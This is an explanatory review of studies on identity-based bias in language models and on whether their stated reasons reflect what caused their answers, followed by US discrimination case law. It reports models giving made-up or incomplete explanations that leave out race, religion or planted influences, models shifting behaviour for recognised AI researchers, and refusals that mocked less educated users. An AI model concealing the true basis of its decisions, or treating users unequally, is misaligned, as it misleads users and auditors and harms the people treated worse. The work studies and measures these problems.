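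Where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed significant gaps, keyword searches and a check by another model found no justifications that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4, whose training had included reasoning, in a scenario where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10–11%. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

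A name suggests other things too, such as class, so the gaps alone don't prove that race and gender caused them. To test this, Karvonen and Marks edited some models' internal representations. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts about Black people and over prompts about white people, and used the difference as a direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

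Suppose *u* is such a direction, scaled to length one, *v* is the model's list of numbers at some point, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*. The edit replaces *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*, which gives every candidate the same neutral value for race and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%. It also worked on anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni group at historically Black Howard or Morehouse, or at mostly white Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had built the edit from quite different prompts, so its success on these CVs is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it.

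The evidence comes from different models, though. The researchers could edit only open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, but the reasoning they checked came from commercial models. They didn't show, for any single model, both that race drove its decisions and that its reasoning left race out.

Reasoning sometimes made the decisions fairer. With Meta's description in the prompt, the commercial models showed racial gaps of 6–9% when they had to answer yes or no immediately, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap came back when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Writing out reasons can therefore change a model's decision, even if those reasons don't include everything that affected it.

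### Searching for factors that models leave out

Karvonen and Marks had to choose in advance which traits to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's religion or tone. For each feature, it then writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it. The model under test makes a decision on each version.

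The researchers focus on pairs in which the decision changed. If it changed significantly more often in one direction than in the other, the feature had an effect. They count the effect as unmentioned if the model cited the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases. They also tighten the statistical threshold to account for the number of features they test.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, gender and Black-sounding names each had an unmentioned effect in five models, again in favour of women and Black candidates. The search also found effects that earlier studies had not tested, such as preferences for Spanish speakers in hiring and for formally written loan applications. To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret biases through its instructions. The method found 85% of these and correctly set aside all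 the biases that the model stated openly.

The effects in hiring were 3–5%, smaller than the 6–12% that Karvonen and Marks found on the same CVs. Arcuschin and colleagues think the effects were smaller because their models reasoned before deciding, which tends to reduce bias. They also treat their figures as lower bounds, because their strict tests discard borderline results.

A model may state a reason other than the real one. Claude Sonnet 4 was given two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision had changed.

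Either explanation would look reasonable alone, but together they apply different standards to the same figures. Comparing them would raise suspicion even though neither mentions religion, which supports the view that unequal reasons can point to a hidden basis. However, the reasons had to differ here because the decisions did. When the model approves both applicants, there is no difference in outcome to explain, so it can give both the same respectable reason.

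Models also vary in how much they leave out. In ordinary responses, GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature 6% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 67.5% of the time. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour in admissions, but in loan decisions it called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count even such a dismissal as a mention, so Grok has fewer unmentioned biases on their list. That doesn't mean it treats people more equally.

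### Unequal estimates behind similar replies

Greg and Lakisha got the same answer, so the most relevant evidence would come from a model that responds to two users alike but treats them differently internally. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this by measuring a model's estimate of its user's expertise.

They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might use, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another that a novice might use. They averaged the model's internal numbers over each set and subtracted the novice average from the expert average to get a direction *e* for expertise. A new message's expertise score is *h*·*e*/‖*e*‖, where *h* is the list of the model's internal numbers at the end of the message. The score measures how far *h* lies along the expert direction.

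The researchers then asked three small open models 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, adding a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman." As one might expect, adults scored higher than children, and people asking about their own line of work mostly scored higher than outsiders. But race, gender and income also affected the scores, and not always in the direction a stereotype would predict. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

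The replies showed much less of this. Fuentes and Mueller measured the replies' reading level with two standard formulas, based on sentence length, word length and how many words are unfamiliar. The reading level hardly changed with the user's race or gender, but users who said they had a high income got more complex replies than those who said they had a low one.

However, reading level is a crude measure of how a model treats someone. "You have led two projects" and "You seem supportive" are about equally easy to read. The replies may have differed in content, including their reasons, without the difference showing up in their reading-level scores.

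To test whether the expertise direction affects decisions, the researchers "steered" the models by adding it to their internal numbers, or subtracting it, while the models judged 111 CVs for an IT job. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B hired 49.6% of candidates, and steering raised this to 74.6% or lowered it to 24.8%. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 95.3% to 98.9% or fell to 41.2%. Gemma-2-9B's rate stayed at 78.4% with upward steering and fell to 52.7% with downward steering.

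Strongly changing the internal estimate from outside can change who gets hired, but this doesn't show that the much smaller differences between real users would do the same. Llama-3-8B often gave rejected candidates higher expertise scores than accepted ones, which suggests that it was relying on something other than those scores.

The hiring test is also weaker evidence of a hidden gap than the paper's main text implies. In the detailed results, hiring rates and expertise scores did not differ significantly by race or gender, so the evidence for unequal estimates comes from the work questions. The similar hiring rates do not prove equal treatment either. With 111 CVs per group, each rate has a margin of error of 4 to 9 percentage points, so a gap as large as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found could easily have gone undetected.

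These models are tiny by current standards, and a leading assistant may not work the same way. But if one did, it could estimate Lakisha's ability as lower than Greg's and still tell both to apply and cite two projects in each reply. An auditor comparing the replies would find nothing wrong.

### Asking a model why

Most users can't inspect a model's internal numbers, but anyone can ask it to explain its answer. To test that explanation, researchers need to know what actually caused the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) knew the cause because they planted it themselves.

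Researchers asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the reasoning trace a thought that the model should leave out an obvious choice. Some of these thoughts were absurd, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, while others sounded plausible, such as avoiding him because pseudoscientists had misused his name. The contents of the trace clearly affected the answer. Across 50 such questions, the inserted thoughts reduced how often the obvious choice appeared from more than 99% of lists to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of thought.

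The researchers then asked why the obvious choice was missing. The models' explanations gave the real reason in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases when it was absurd, and in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% when it was plausible. The other explanations were made up. One common explanation for leaving out Einstein was that the list favoured scientists who had worked mainly in the 20th century.

All three models were least likely to report the reasons that sounded worst. If the same is true of reasons based on a user's race, Lakisha can rely least on the assistant's explanation when the real reason would offend her. However, planting a thought is an odd way to test this. A model might deny that a sentence about hating humans influenced it because the sentence is so unlike anything it would normally write, and it might report thoughts it produced unaided more accurately.

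Models can also detect an influence but be wrong about its effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave five families of models choices such as which of two groups of people to save. They added a cue, usually a single sentence, that favoured one group, and in a separate run they added a matching cue that favoured the other. On three sets of questions, these cues shifted the models' choices by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points.

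Some cues moved answers away from the user's stated preference. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose to save old people rather than young ones 42% of the time. That rate fell to 11% when the user expressed a preference for saving the young, but it also fell, to 26%, when the user preferred saving the old.

The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice and whether it had. In 78% of the trials where a cue had backfired, the model identified the cue correctly but said it had made no difference. Most of these denials came from GPT-5.2. Few cues backfired with DeepSeek's model, and when they did, it usually acknowledged that the cue had pushed its choice the other way.

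A model can correctly deny that a cue affected a single choice even when the cue affects its choices overall. In the example above, GPT-5.2 chose the young 58% of the time, and 74% when the user preferred the old. If the user's preference changed no choices in the opposite direction, it was responsible for about one in five of the choices of the young (16 ÷ 74). A model that denied the influence every time would be right about most of its choices but wrong about the overall pattern. Similarly, an assistant that tells Lakisha her name made no difference could be right about her answer even if names affect its answers overall, and only a comparison of many runs can show whether they do.

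Blandfort and colleagues also sorted reasoning traces by whether the model followed the cue, claimed to ignore it, argued against it or left it out. The traces from backfires typically contained arguments about fairness or discrimination, which suggests that the models overcorrected for pressure they treated as improper. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that a user's name had no effect just because the model wrote that it was irrelevant. The model may have shifted its answer in the opposite direction to avoid seeming biased.

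### Users whom the model recognises

The cues in those experiments were sentences that a model could quote and discuss, which are more conspicuous than a name or an e-mail address. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the user's e-mail address, to test whether models treat particular people differently. They tried 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 members of the general public.

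The tasks had nothing to do with who was asking, such as grading a reply or having Claude say how confident it was that it would do what it had just said it would. On average, the effects were small. For the well-known AI figures, Claude's grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10 and its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower than for the general public. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence was 5.0 percentage points lower.

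Claude's reasoning mentioned the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions. But the drop in confidence was almost as large when they turned reasoning off, which means it didn't depend on anything Claude wrote about the user.

When the researchers instead described an unknown user's work, for instance as testing Claude for misbehaviour, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user or the possibility of a test much more often, and turning reasoning off weakened the effect far more. A reasoning trace may therefore be a better guide to what produced the answer when a user states who she is than when the model recognises her name. If this also holds for ordinary people, an auditor could learn more from the trace when Lakisha says she is a Black woman than when she only signs her message.

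Newer models also seem to mention the user less often in their reasoning. Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models using Askell's identity. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Yet 22 of the 24 models reported lower confidence for Askell than for ordinary users, so an auditor relying on these mentions would wrongly conclude that most of the newer models had stopped responding to the user's identity.

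### What reasoning traces can still reveal

A trace can contain useful signs of bias even if it doesn't accurately describe what produced the answer. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in traces from models answering multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions give enough information to determine the answer, and for others the right choice is "unknown". The researchers counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and matched a stereotype.

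The researchers used a language model to label each trace for six kinds of behaviour, after checking its labels against human ones. In 125,487 traces from two Qwen3 models, only 0.72% of answers were biased. The best predictor of a biased answer was what they call overthinking, in which the model repeatedly expresses doubt about its reasoning or keeps returning to the same options. Biased answers were also more likely when the model brought in outside claims about a group, such as a half-remembered study linking poverty to drug use.

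Openly stereotyped remarks were a less reliable sign, because they predicted biased answers only when the text left the question open. When overthinking occurred with a stereotyped remark or an outside claim about a group, up to 30% of answers were biased, more than 40 times the usual rate.

These signs are useful in practice. Ramineni and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer each question eight times and took the most common answer, which was biased in 12.4% of cases. When they first discarded the attempts whose traces looked suspicious, the figure fell to 7.4%. Their method doesn't require the traces to be faithful, and they don't claim that the traces are.

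An auditor could use the same approach on Greg and Lakisha. If the assistant's traces move directly from the record to a yes for Greg, but go back and forth before reaching the same yes for Lakisha, the difference would be worth investigating even if every sentence in her traces were polite. The auditor would need to check that the signs work for career advice, since the researchers developed them on multiple-choice questions.

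### What an observer can infer

An observer can directly compare the reasons given to Greg and Lakisha but has to infer what caused each answer. Whether the reasons match or differ, the causes could be the same or different, and the observer can't tell which from the replies alone.

| Reasons | Causes | What happened | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both records produced a yes, and both users heard about their projects | The replies fit equal treatment but don't prove it |
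| Same | Different | Lakisha's name affected her answer, but both users heard about their projects | Nothing in the replies gives the difference away, so the observer may wrongly infer equal treatment |
| Different | Same | Both records produced a yes, and Lakisha's name changed only her explanation | Over many runs, the name affected the explanation, but the observer can't assume that it affected the answer |
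| Different | Different | Lakisha's name affected both her answer and her explanation | The observer has grounds for suspicion, but needs other tests to confirm it |

Matching reasons should reassure an observer more with some models than with others. If a model often mentions identity when it affects the answer, as Grok did in some tasks, then leaving out Lakisha's name is some evidence that the name did not affect the answer. The same omission is very weak evidence from a model that hardly ever mentions identity, even when its answers are fair.

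When the reasons differ, matched and placebo pairs can show that the name changed the explanation, even if the explanation isn't faithful. To find out whether the name also affected the answer, an auditor with access to an open model could neutralise the model's race and gender directions, as Karvonen and Marks did, and test it on weaker and weaker records. If Lakisha's explanations became more like Greg's but her answers stayed the same, the name had probably affected only the explanations. If some of her answers in close cases also changed, the name had affected the advice too.

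## How much do reasons vary when answers do not?

To measure how much an assistant's reasons vary on their own, a researcher has to hold the answer fixed. Veldanda did this by writing the decision into each prompt and changing only the person it concerned, so the two replies in a pair could differ only in how they explained the decision.

He wrote 80 prompt templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, and ran them on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. That gave him 400 pairs of explanations, which he compared on eight automatic measures of five kinds of difference:

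- length, by number of words and number of distinct reasons
- tone, from negative to positive
- hedging, by how often words such as "might" and "unclear" appear
- vocabulary, by reading level, variety of words and share of technical terms
- how far the explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision about the same person, since one that hardly changes is probably boilerplate

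On average, the two explanations in a pair differed by 29.9 words, 3.7 reasons and two grade levels in reading difficulty. The medians were much lower (13.5 words, two reasons and 1.3 grades), so a minority of very unequal pairs pulled the averages up. Many of these pairs probably came from Qwen3, which sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Its average gap was 74.0 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama. Veldanda reports that the gaps were statistically significant on all eight measures, with effect sizes from 0.46 (small) to 0.86 (large), and concludes that models give different groups unequal explanations for identical decisions.

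Most of these measures detect differences in wording. The number of reasons comes closest to measuring differences in which reasons the model selects, but the program counts groups of sentences with similar meanings without checking that each group contains a reason. None of the eight measures would detect a model judging Greg by his record and Lakisha by her temperament.

### What chance alone would produce

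The bigger problem is that the main results use absolute gaps. The gap is 30 whether Greg's explanation is 30 words longer than Lakisha's or 30 words shorter. Veldanda then tests whether the typical gap is greater than zero. Almost any two different prompts will pass this test, because two long explanations are rarely exactly the same length.

Veldanda's p-values depend very little on the data. They come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks differences by size and then compares the positive ones with the negative ones. Absolute gaps are never negative, so the result depends only on how many are not zero. With 400 non-zero gaps, the p-value is about 10⁻⁶⁷ whether each gap is one word or a thousand. Veldanda reports 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ for four of the eight measures.

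His effect size is the mean of the absolute gaps divided by their standard deviation. To work out what it would be if identity made no difference, let *D* be the signed difference between two explanations, such as Greg's word count minus Lakisha's. Suppose *D* is noise, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

- The mean of |*D*| is then σ√(2/π), or about 0.798σ.
- The mean of *D*² is σ², so the variance of |*D*| is σ² − (2/π)σ², and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − 2/π), or about 0.603σ.
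- Dividing the first by the second gives √(2/(π − 2)), or about 1.32.

Because σ cancels out, a model whose explanations vary a lot and one whose explanations hardly vary would both score 1.32, even if neither treated any group differently. Veldanda's scale counts 0.8 or more as large, so noise alone would count as a large disparity. All eight of his effect sizes are below 1.32.

His models may still have varied as much as chance would predict. The ratio also falls when a few gaps are very large, which breaks the assumption of a normal distribution. Suppose nine pairs in ten differ by 10 words, the tenth differs by 200, and a coin toss decides who gets the longer explanation. The mean gap is 29 words and the standard deviation is 57, so the effect size is 0.51. Veldanda's figures for length are 29.9 words and 0.46. A process with no group effect could therefore come very close to his headline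 result on length.

Veldanda set the models' randomness to zero and changed only the identity in the prompt, so in a sense that change caused every difference in the replies. But a new name can change a model's reply even if the group it suggests has no effect. Even replacing Greg with Brad gives the model slightly different text to continue, and one different word early in a reply can change everything after it.

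### Signed differences

A group effect has a direction, so it shows up in signed differences. If we always subtract in the same order, noise tends to cancel out, because random variation gives Greg the higher value about as often as it does Lakisha. Veldanda reports signed differences for five of his eight measures. The table gives four of them, with a dagger for each result he found significant. The fifth, for the share of technical terms, was close to zero in every comparison.

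| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons | Reading grade | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3† | +1.25† | −0.46 | +0.01 |
| Racial minorities minus White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55† | +0.58† | +0.04 |
| People in more than one minority group minus others | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.01 |

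Only four of the 25 signed results were significant. Women got longer explanations with more reasons in them, and Muslims got explanations with fewer reasons and harder language. No difference by race or in tone was significant. Hedging had one of the largest effect sizes in the main results, but Veldanda gives no signed difference for it, so we can't tell whether the models hedged more with any group.

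Even the four significant results are weak evidence. With 25 tests at the 5% level, we would expect one or two to be significant by chance. Four is more than that, but the tests overlap, since a longer explanation usually contains more reasons. The 105 comparisons of women and men also come from only 21 templates, each run on five models, so they are not independent. The gap in reasons between Muslims and Christians has a p-value of 0.032, whereas a strict correction for 25 tests would require 0.002. That comparison uses only eight templates. It deserves a larger study, because fewer reasons could leave Muslim applicants less able to challenge a decision.

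Veldanda also tried telling Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, the models with the largest gaps, either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in word count, tone, hedging or vocabulary. When he told Qwen3 to ignore identity, its average gap in length rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words, though the increase was not significant. He suggests that models may learn these inequalities in training, so that a prompt can't remove them. A simpler explanation is that identity caused few of the gaps, in which case telling a model to ignore it would change little.

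The instructions did have a large effect on one measure, reducing by 78–95% the gap in how far explanations changed with the decision. Veldanda warns that this may not be an improvement, because the models could have started giving everyone equally generic explanations.

### Why placebo pairs are needed as well

Averaging signed differences can miss a real effect. Suppose an assistant gives women longer explanations than men about medical decisions and shorter ones about hiring. The two differences could cancel out in the average, even though the assistant treats women and men differently in both cases.

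Placebo pairs, which compare two names of the same kind, can show whether the kind of name affects the explanations. If explanations for Greg and Lakisha differ by 30 words on average, and those for Greg and Brad by only 12, something that separates the two kinds of names is probably making the first gap larger. The researcher needs many names of each kind, because Brad might also differ from Greg in other ways, such as how old he sounds.

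For *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) collected 168,000 responses by running 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names. In each prompt, a user asked for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle. Names associated with Black women got the least favourable figures, and the large number of names let the researchers check that a few unusual ones did not cause this result. When the prompt also included a relevant number, such as a car's estimated value, the gaps disappeared in most scenarios. The researchers asked for numbers because comparing written answers takes subjective judgement. That difficulty may also help explain why so few researchers have studied reasons.

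Using a model as the judge doesn't remove this problem. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether differences between two replies reflected harmful stereotypes. When they told it which reply had gone to which group, it called nearly any difference harmful, and it often called the same pair harmful again when they swapped the labels. They solved this by hiding the groups and asking which reply would stereotypically go to which group. An auditor comparing Greg's and Lakisha's reasons should probably do the same, since a judge who knows which reply is Lakisha's may see a stereotype in any difference.

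### When the identity is the user's

Veldanda varied the person a decision was about, while Eloundou and colleagues varied the user by changing the name ChatGPT had stored. Across 100,000 real chats with GPT-4o mini, replies to women used more everyday language and gave simpler explanations in about 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Replies to men were slightly more likely to use technical terms and to elaborate on each point in a list. These differences have a consistent direction, so random variation between replies can't produce them by itself. But the shift is tiny, and the model's ratings of features such as simple language agreed only weakly with people's.

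This study did not hold the answers fixed, and they differed for Anthony and Ashley. Harmful gender stereotypes were rare, with net rates below 1% in every area studied, and were most common when users asked for stories. The study therefore suggests that names make little difference to the style of most replies, but it doesn't show how reasons vary when the advice is identical.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a user profile and then a test of emotional understanding. The questions are about other people. In one, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the model has to say how he probably feels. The correct answer is joy, whoever is asking. The researchers had removed nine of the 42 questions because the right answer might reasonably depend on someone's background.

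The answers changed with the user's profile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.9% right with no profile, 80.1% when the profile described a privileged user and 77.4% when it described a disadvantaged one. Most of the fall therefore came from having any profile. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged user than for the privileged one, and several other strong models had gaps in the same direction. When Fang and colleagues read reasoning traces from wrong answers, they found that most models had brought the user's profile into a question about somebody else. In these cases the reasons and the answers changed together, so the study can't show what happens to reasons when answers stay the same.

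A third study did find that the reason changed more often than the answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, once answering instantly and once in a thinking mode that lets the model reason first. Each model gave a verdict and said which ethical theory it relied on, choosing from six options such as utilitarian or deontological. Switching modes changed the verdict in 1–9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the theory in 9–19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict in 1% and its theory in 9%.

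This comparison is between modes, not people, so it isn't evidence about Greg and Lakisha. The user's identity never varied. Madur varied the identity of someone in the story in 30 of the 100 scenarios, but the figures for changed theories cover all of them.

The theory also had more room to change than the verdict, since it had six options and the verdict had two. Madur asked each question three times in each mode without changing it, and the theory varied between runs in 4–22 scenarios out of 100, while the verdict varied in 0–7. Much of the relabelling could therefore be ordinary variation. This suggests that we should expect reasons to differ more than answers between any two users, even two men with the same name.

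### Do the answers really stay equal?

The invented case assumes that Greg and Lakisha get the same answer. Veldanda could guarantee this by fixing the decision, but a real assistant has to make the decision itself.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% when the user was described as a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American, and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. Its accuracy was therefore lowest when the user was both foreign and less educated. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same test.

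Claude also refused to answer less educated users who were not native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused questions on topics such as nuclear power and anatomy that it answered for others.

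These models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current assistants. As with the results of Fang and colleagues, the comparisons also need care. Llama 3 8B's score on the science questions fell from 88.7% to 66.0% for the less educated Iranian, but it also fell to 67.4% for a highly educated American, so the first drop alone is weak evidence of discrimination. The model scored 89–91% with six other biographies of highly educated people, so the way a biography is written seems to matter as well as the education it describes. For Claude, the large gap between two Iranian biographies is much better evidence that the user's education mattered.

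Kearney and colleagues found that differences were common but mostly small. In some areas, the two models they tested responded differently to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half the questions. Yet the largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400. The researchers distinguish "sensitivity", the share of questions on which a group gets significantly different responses, from "bias", a consistent difference in one direction across all the questions. A model can be very sensitive but hardly biased if it favours women on some questions and men on others.

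For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability that the model would say yes. A significant difference might mean that this probability moved from 55% to 52%, so most users would still get the same answer. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, so their figures overstate how often identity would matter for typical questions but are useful for close cases. Some differences had a clear direction. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the rules didn't depend on gender.

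Reasoning before answering can create differences between answers as well as remove them. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, gave three open models records of people's work, criminal history or finances and asked whether each person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a debt. They then asked again with only the person's sex or race changed. Of 41,404 usable pairs, 688 (1.7%) got mismatched answers without thinking and 3,576 (8.6%) with thinking. Thinking resolved 620 mismatches and created 3,508.

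This makes thinking look more harmful than it was, because there were few mismatches to resolve. Thinking resolved 90% of them and created mismatches in 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed. Pan and colleagues show that even if thinking changed the two answers in each pair independently, it would create more mismatches than it resolved, because so many pairs start out in agreement.

The new mismatches also split fairly evenly. In 1,638, the model answered yes only for the man or the White person, and in 1,870, only for the woman or the non-White person. A placebo change to the same records, such as a trivial difference in wording, would show how many mismatches long chains of reasoning produce even when race and gender stay the same.

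Some group effects are clear despite the even split. When the model QwQ-32B predicted reoffending, thinking created 351 mismatches. In 269 of them, it predicted that only the non-White person would reoffend, and in 82 that only the White person would. With Qwen3, thinking created almost as many mismatches on the same task, but they split 174 to 170. An auditor who only counted mismatches would think the two models were about equally bad, and one who pooled all the results would miss the problem with QwQ.

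Thinking also made the models much more confident. In the pairs where it created a mismatch, the average difference between the two people in the probability of a yes rose from 2.4 to 83.5 percentage points. Typically, the answer for one person stayed the same while the answer for the other moved to the opposite extreme. If an assistant did the same with Greg and Lakisha, each might get a firm, well-argued answer and see no sign that the model had nearly given them both the same one.

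### The same identity, signalled differently

Whether answers stay equal also depends on how the assistant learns who is asking. Tonneau and colleagues tested their four kinds of signal on nine combinations of a model and a type of advice. In eight of them, one signal showed Black users getting higher or more favourable answers than White users while another showed the reverse, and both differences were statistically significant. The same happened with gender. A researcher using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

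One reason is that models don't always pick up the identity the researchers meant to signal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 recognised this 99% of the time. The models inferred it from a name in 5–36% of cases, depending on the model and the list of names, and from an earlier conversation in under 2%.

A model may also respond to how a user writes without linking it to a group. OLMo 2 never inferred from African American Vernacular English that a user was Black, but its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than either other model's did. If a user's dialect alone changes the advice she gets, it hardly matters to her whether the model has guessed her race.

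In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found that the number of differences also depends on how the user's identity is signalled. They tested seven models on 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or ethnicity. They found significant differences between groups in only one combination when the user's name was in the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives before the user's message), but in 20 when users stated their identity in their own message. Real earlier conversations, which the researchers consider the most realistic signal, produced differences in nine combinations, and another signal showed exactly the same pattern in only two of those.

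Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a request for a personalised answer. If so, Lakisha might be treated quite differently if she writes "I am a Black woman" than if she only signs her name, even though she did not intend the statement as a request.

Both studies mainly measured short answers rather than reasons, but they make it risky to generalise from Veldanda's results, which rely largely on names. The small differences he found might grow, vanish or reverse if the prompts stated people's race or religion outright. If an auditor signed messages as Lakisha and found that the reasons she was given matched Greg's, the auditor would still know little about the reasons she would get after mentioning her race, or after writing to the assistant for months in her own dialect.

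## Does a bad reason count if the answer would have been the same?

Suppose further tests show that Lakisha's name lowered the assistant's opinion of her, but not by enough to change its answer. US judges have faced similar cases since the 1970s, mostly involving people who lost jobs, and they treat them differently depending on the law involved.

### Six points off

An assistant scores each user's record out of 100 and says "apply" when the score reaches 60. When a user has a name like Lakisha's, it takes off 6 points.

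| Score on the record | Score after the deduction | Answer without the deduction | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 49 | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| 63 | 57 | Apply | Don't apply |
| 75 | 69 | Apply | Apply |

Identity is a motivating factor for all three users, because it counted against them. It is a but-for cause of the answer only for the user at 63, who would otherwise have heard "apply". In general, identity is a but-for cause when the score on the record is at least 60 but less than 66, because subtracting 6 then brings it below 60.

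An outcome can have more than one but-for cause. The user at 63 would also have been told to apply if her record had earned 66, so her record and her name were both but-for causes of the bad answer.

If these users' scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, the deduction flips 6 ÷ 50, or 12%, of their answers. An auditor who tests only strong candidates, with scores of 66 or more, will never see a flip. An auditor who draws ten records at random from the whole range still has about a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) of seeing none.

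Real assistants are less consistent. Suppose chance adds or removes up to 5 points on each run, with every amount equally likely. The deduction still flips 12% of answers, but the users affected now have scores anywhere from 55 to 71. It still can't change the answer for the user at 75.

### A teacher and a radio station

The leading cases are about people who, like the user at 55, were refused and might have been refused anyway. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher whose school board had declined to renew his contract. He had argued with cafeteria staff, sworn about students and made an obscene gesture at two girls. He had also called a radio station and told it about a memo on how teachers should dress. The board's letter to him cited both the gesture and the call.

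The trial judge held that the First Amendment protected the call. He ordered the board to take Doyle back because the call had played a substantial part in its decision. The Supreme Court unanimously thought this went too far, since making the call could leave a teacher with a poor record better off than keeping quiet. It held that Doyle had to show the call was a motivating factor. The board could then defeat his claim by proving that it would probably have let him go anyway, which is known as the same-decision defence.

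Under the Court's reasoning, the users at 63 and 55 are different cases. An employer must not reject a "borderline or marginal candidate" because of protected conduct. But it may still reject a candidate it would have rejected on his record anyway, even if the protected conduct made it "more certain" of its decision. The user at 55 is like the second candidate, because the deduction only turns a no by 5 points into a no by 11.

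The worry about rewarding people is weaker for names, because nobody takes a name in order to complain about an assistant later, whereas Doyle chose to call the radio station. The other half of the argument still holds, because if the developer compensated the user at 55 by telling her to apply, she would get bad advice.

### A partner who needed "charm school"

Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse when the partners in her Washington office proposed her for partnership in 1982. Only 7 of the firm's 662 partners were women, and she was the only woman among that year's 88 candidates. She had helped win a $25 million contract with the State Department, and the trial judge found that no other candidate had a comparable record of securing major contracts. But even her supporters said she could be harsh and impatient with staff. The firm admitted 47 candidates,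 rejected 21 and put 20 on hold, including Hopkins. Her office later refused to propose her again.

In written comments on the candidates, one partner called Hopkins "macho" and another recommended "a course at charm school". The partner who explained the decision to her advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely", wear make-up and jewellery, and have her hair styled.

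The trial judge accepted that the firm's complaints about her treatment of staff were genuine and not a pretext, but he also found that stereotypes about women had influenced the decision. The *McDonnell Douglas* method is meant for finding the true reason behind a false one, so it is little help when both reasons are true.

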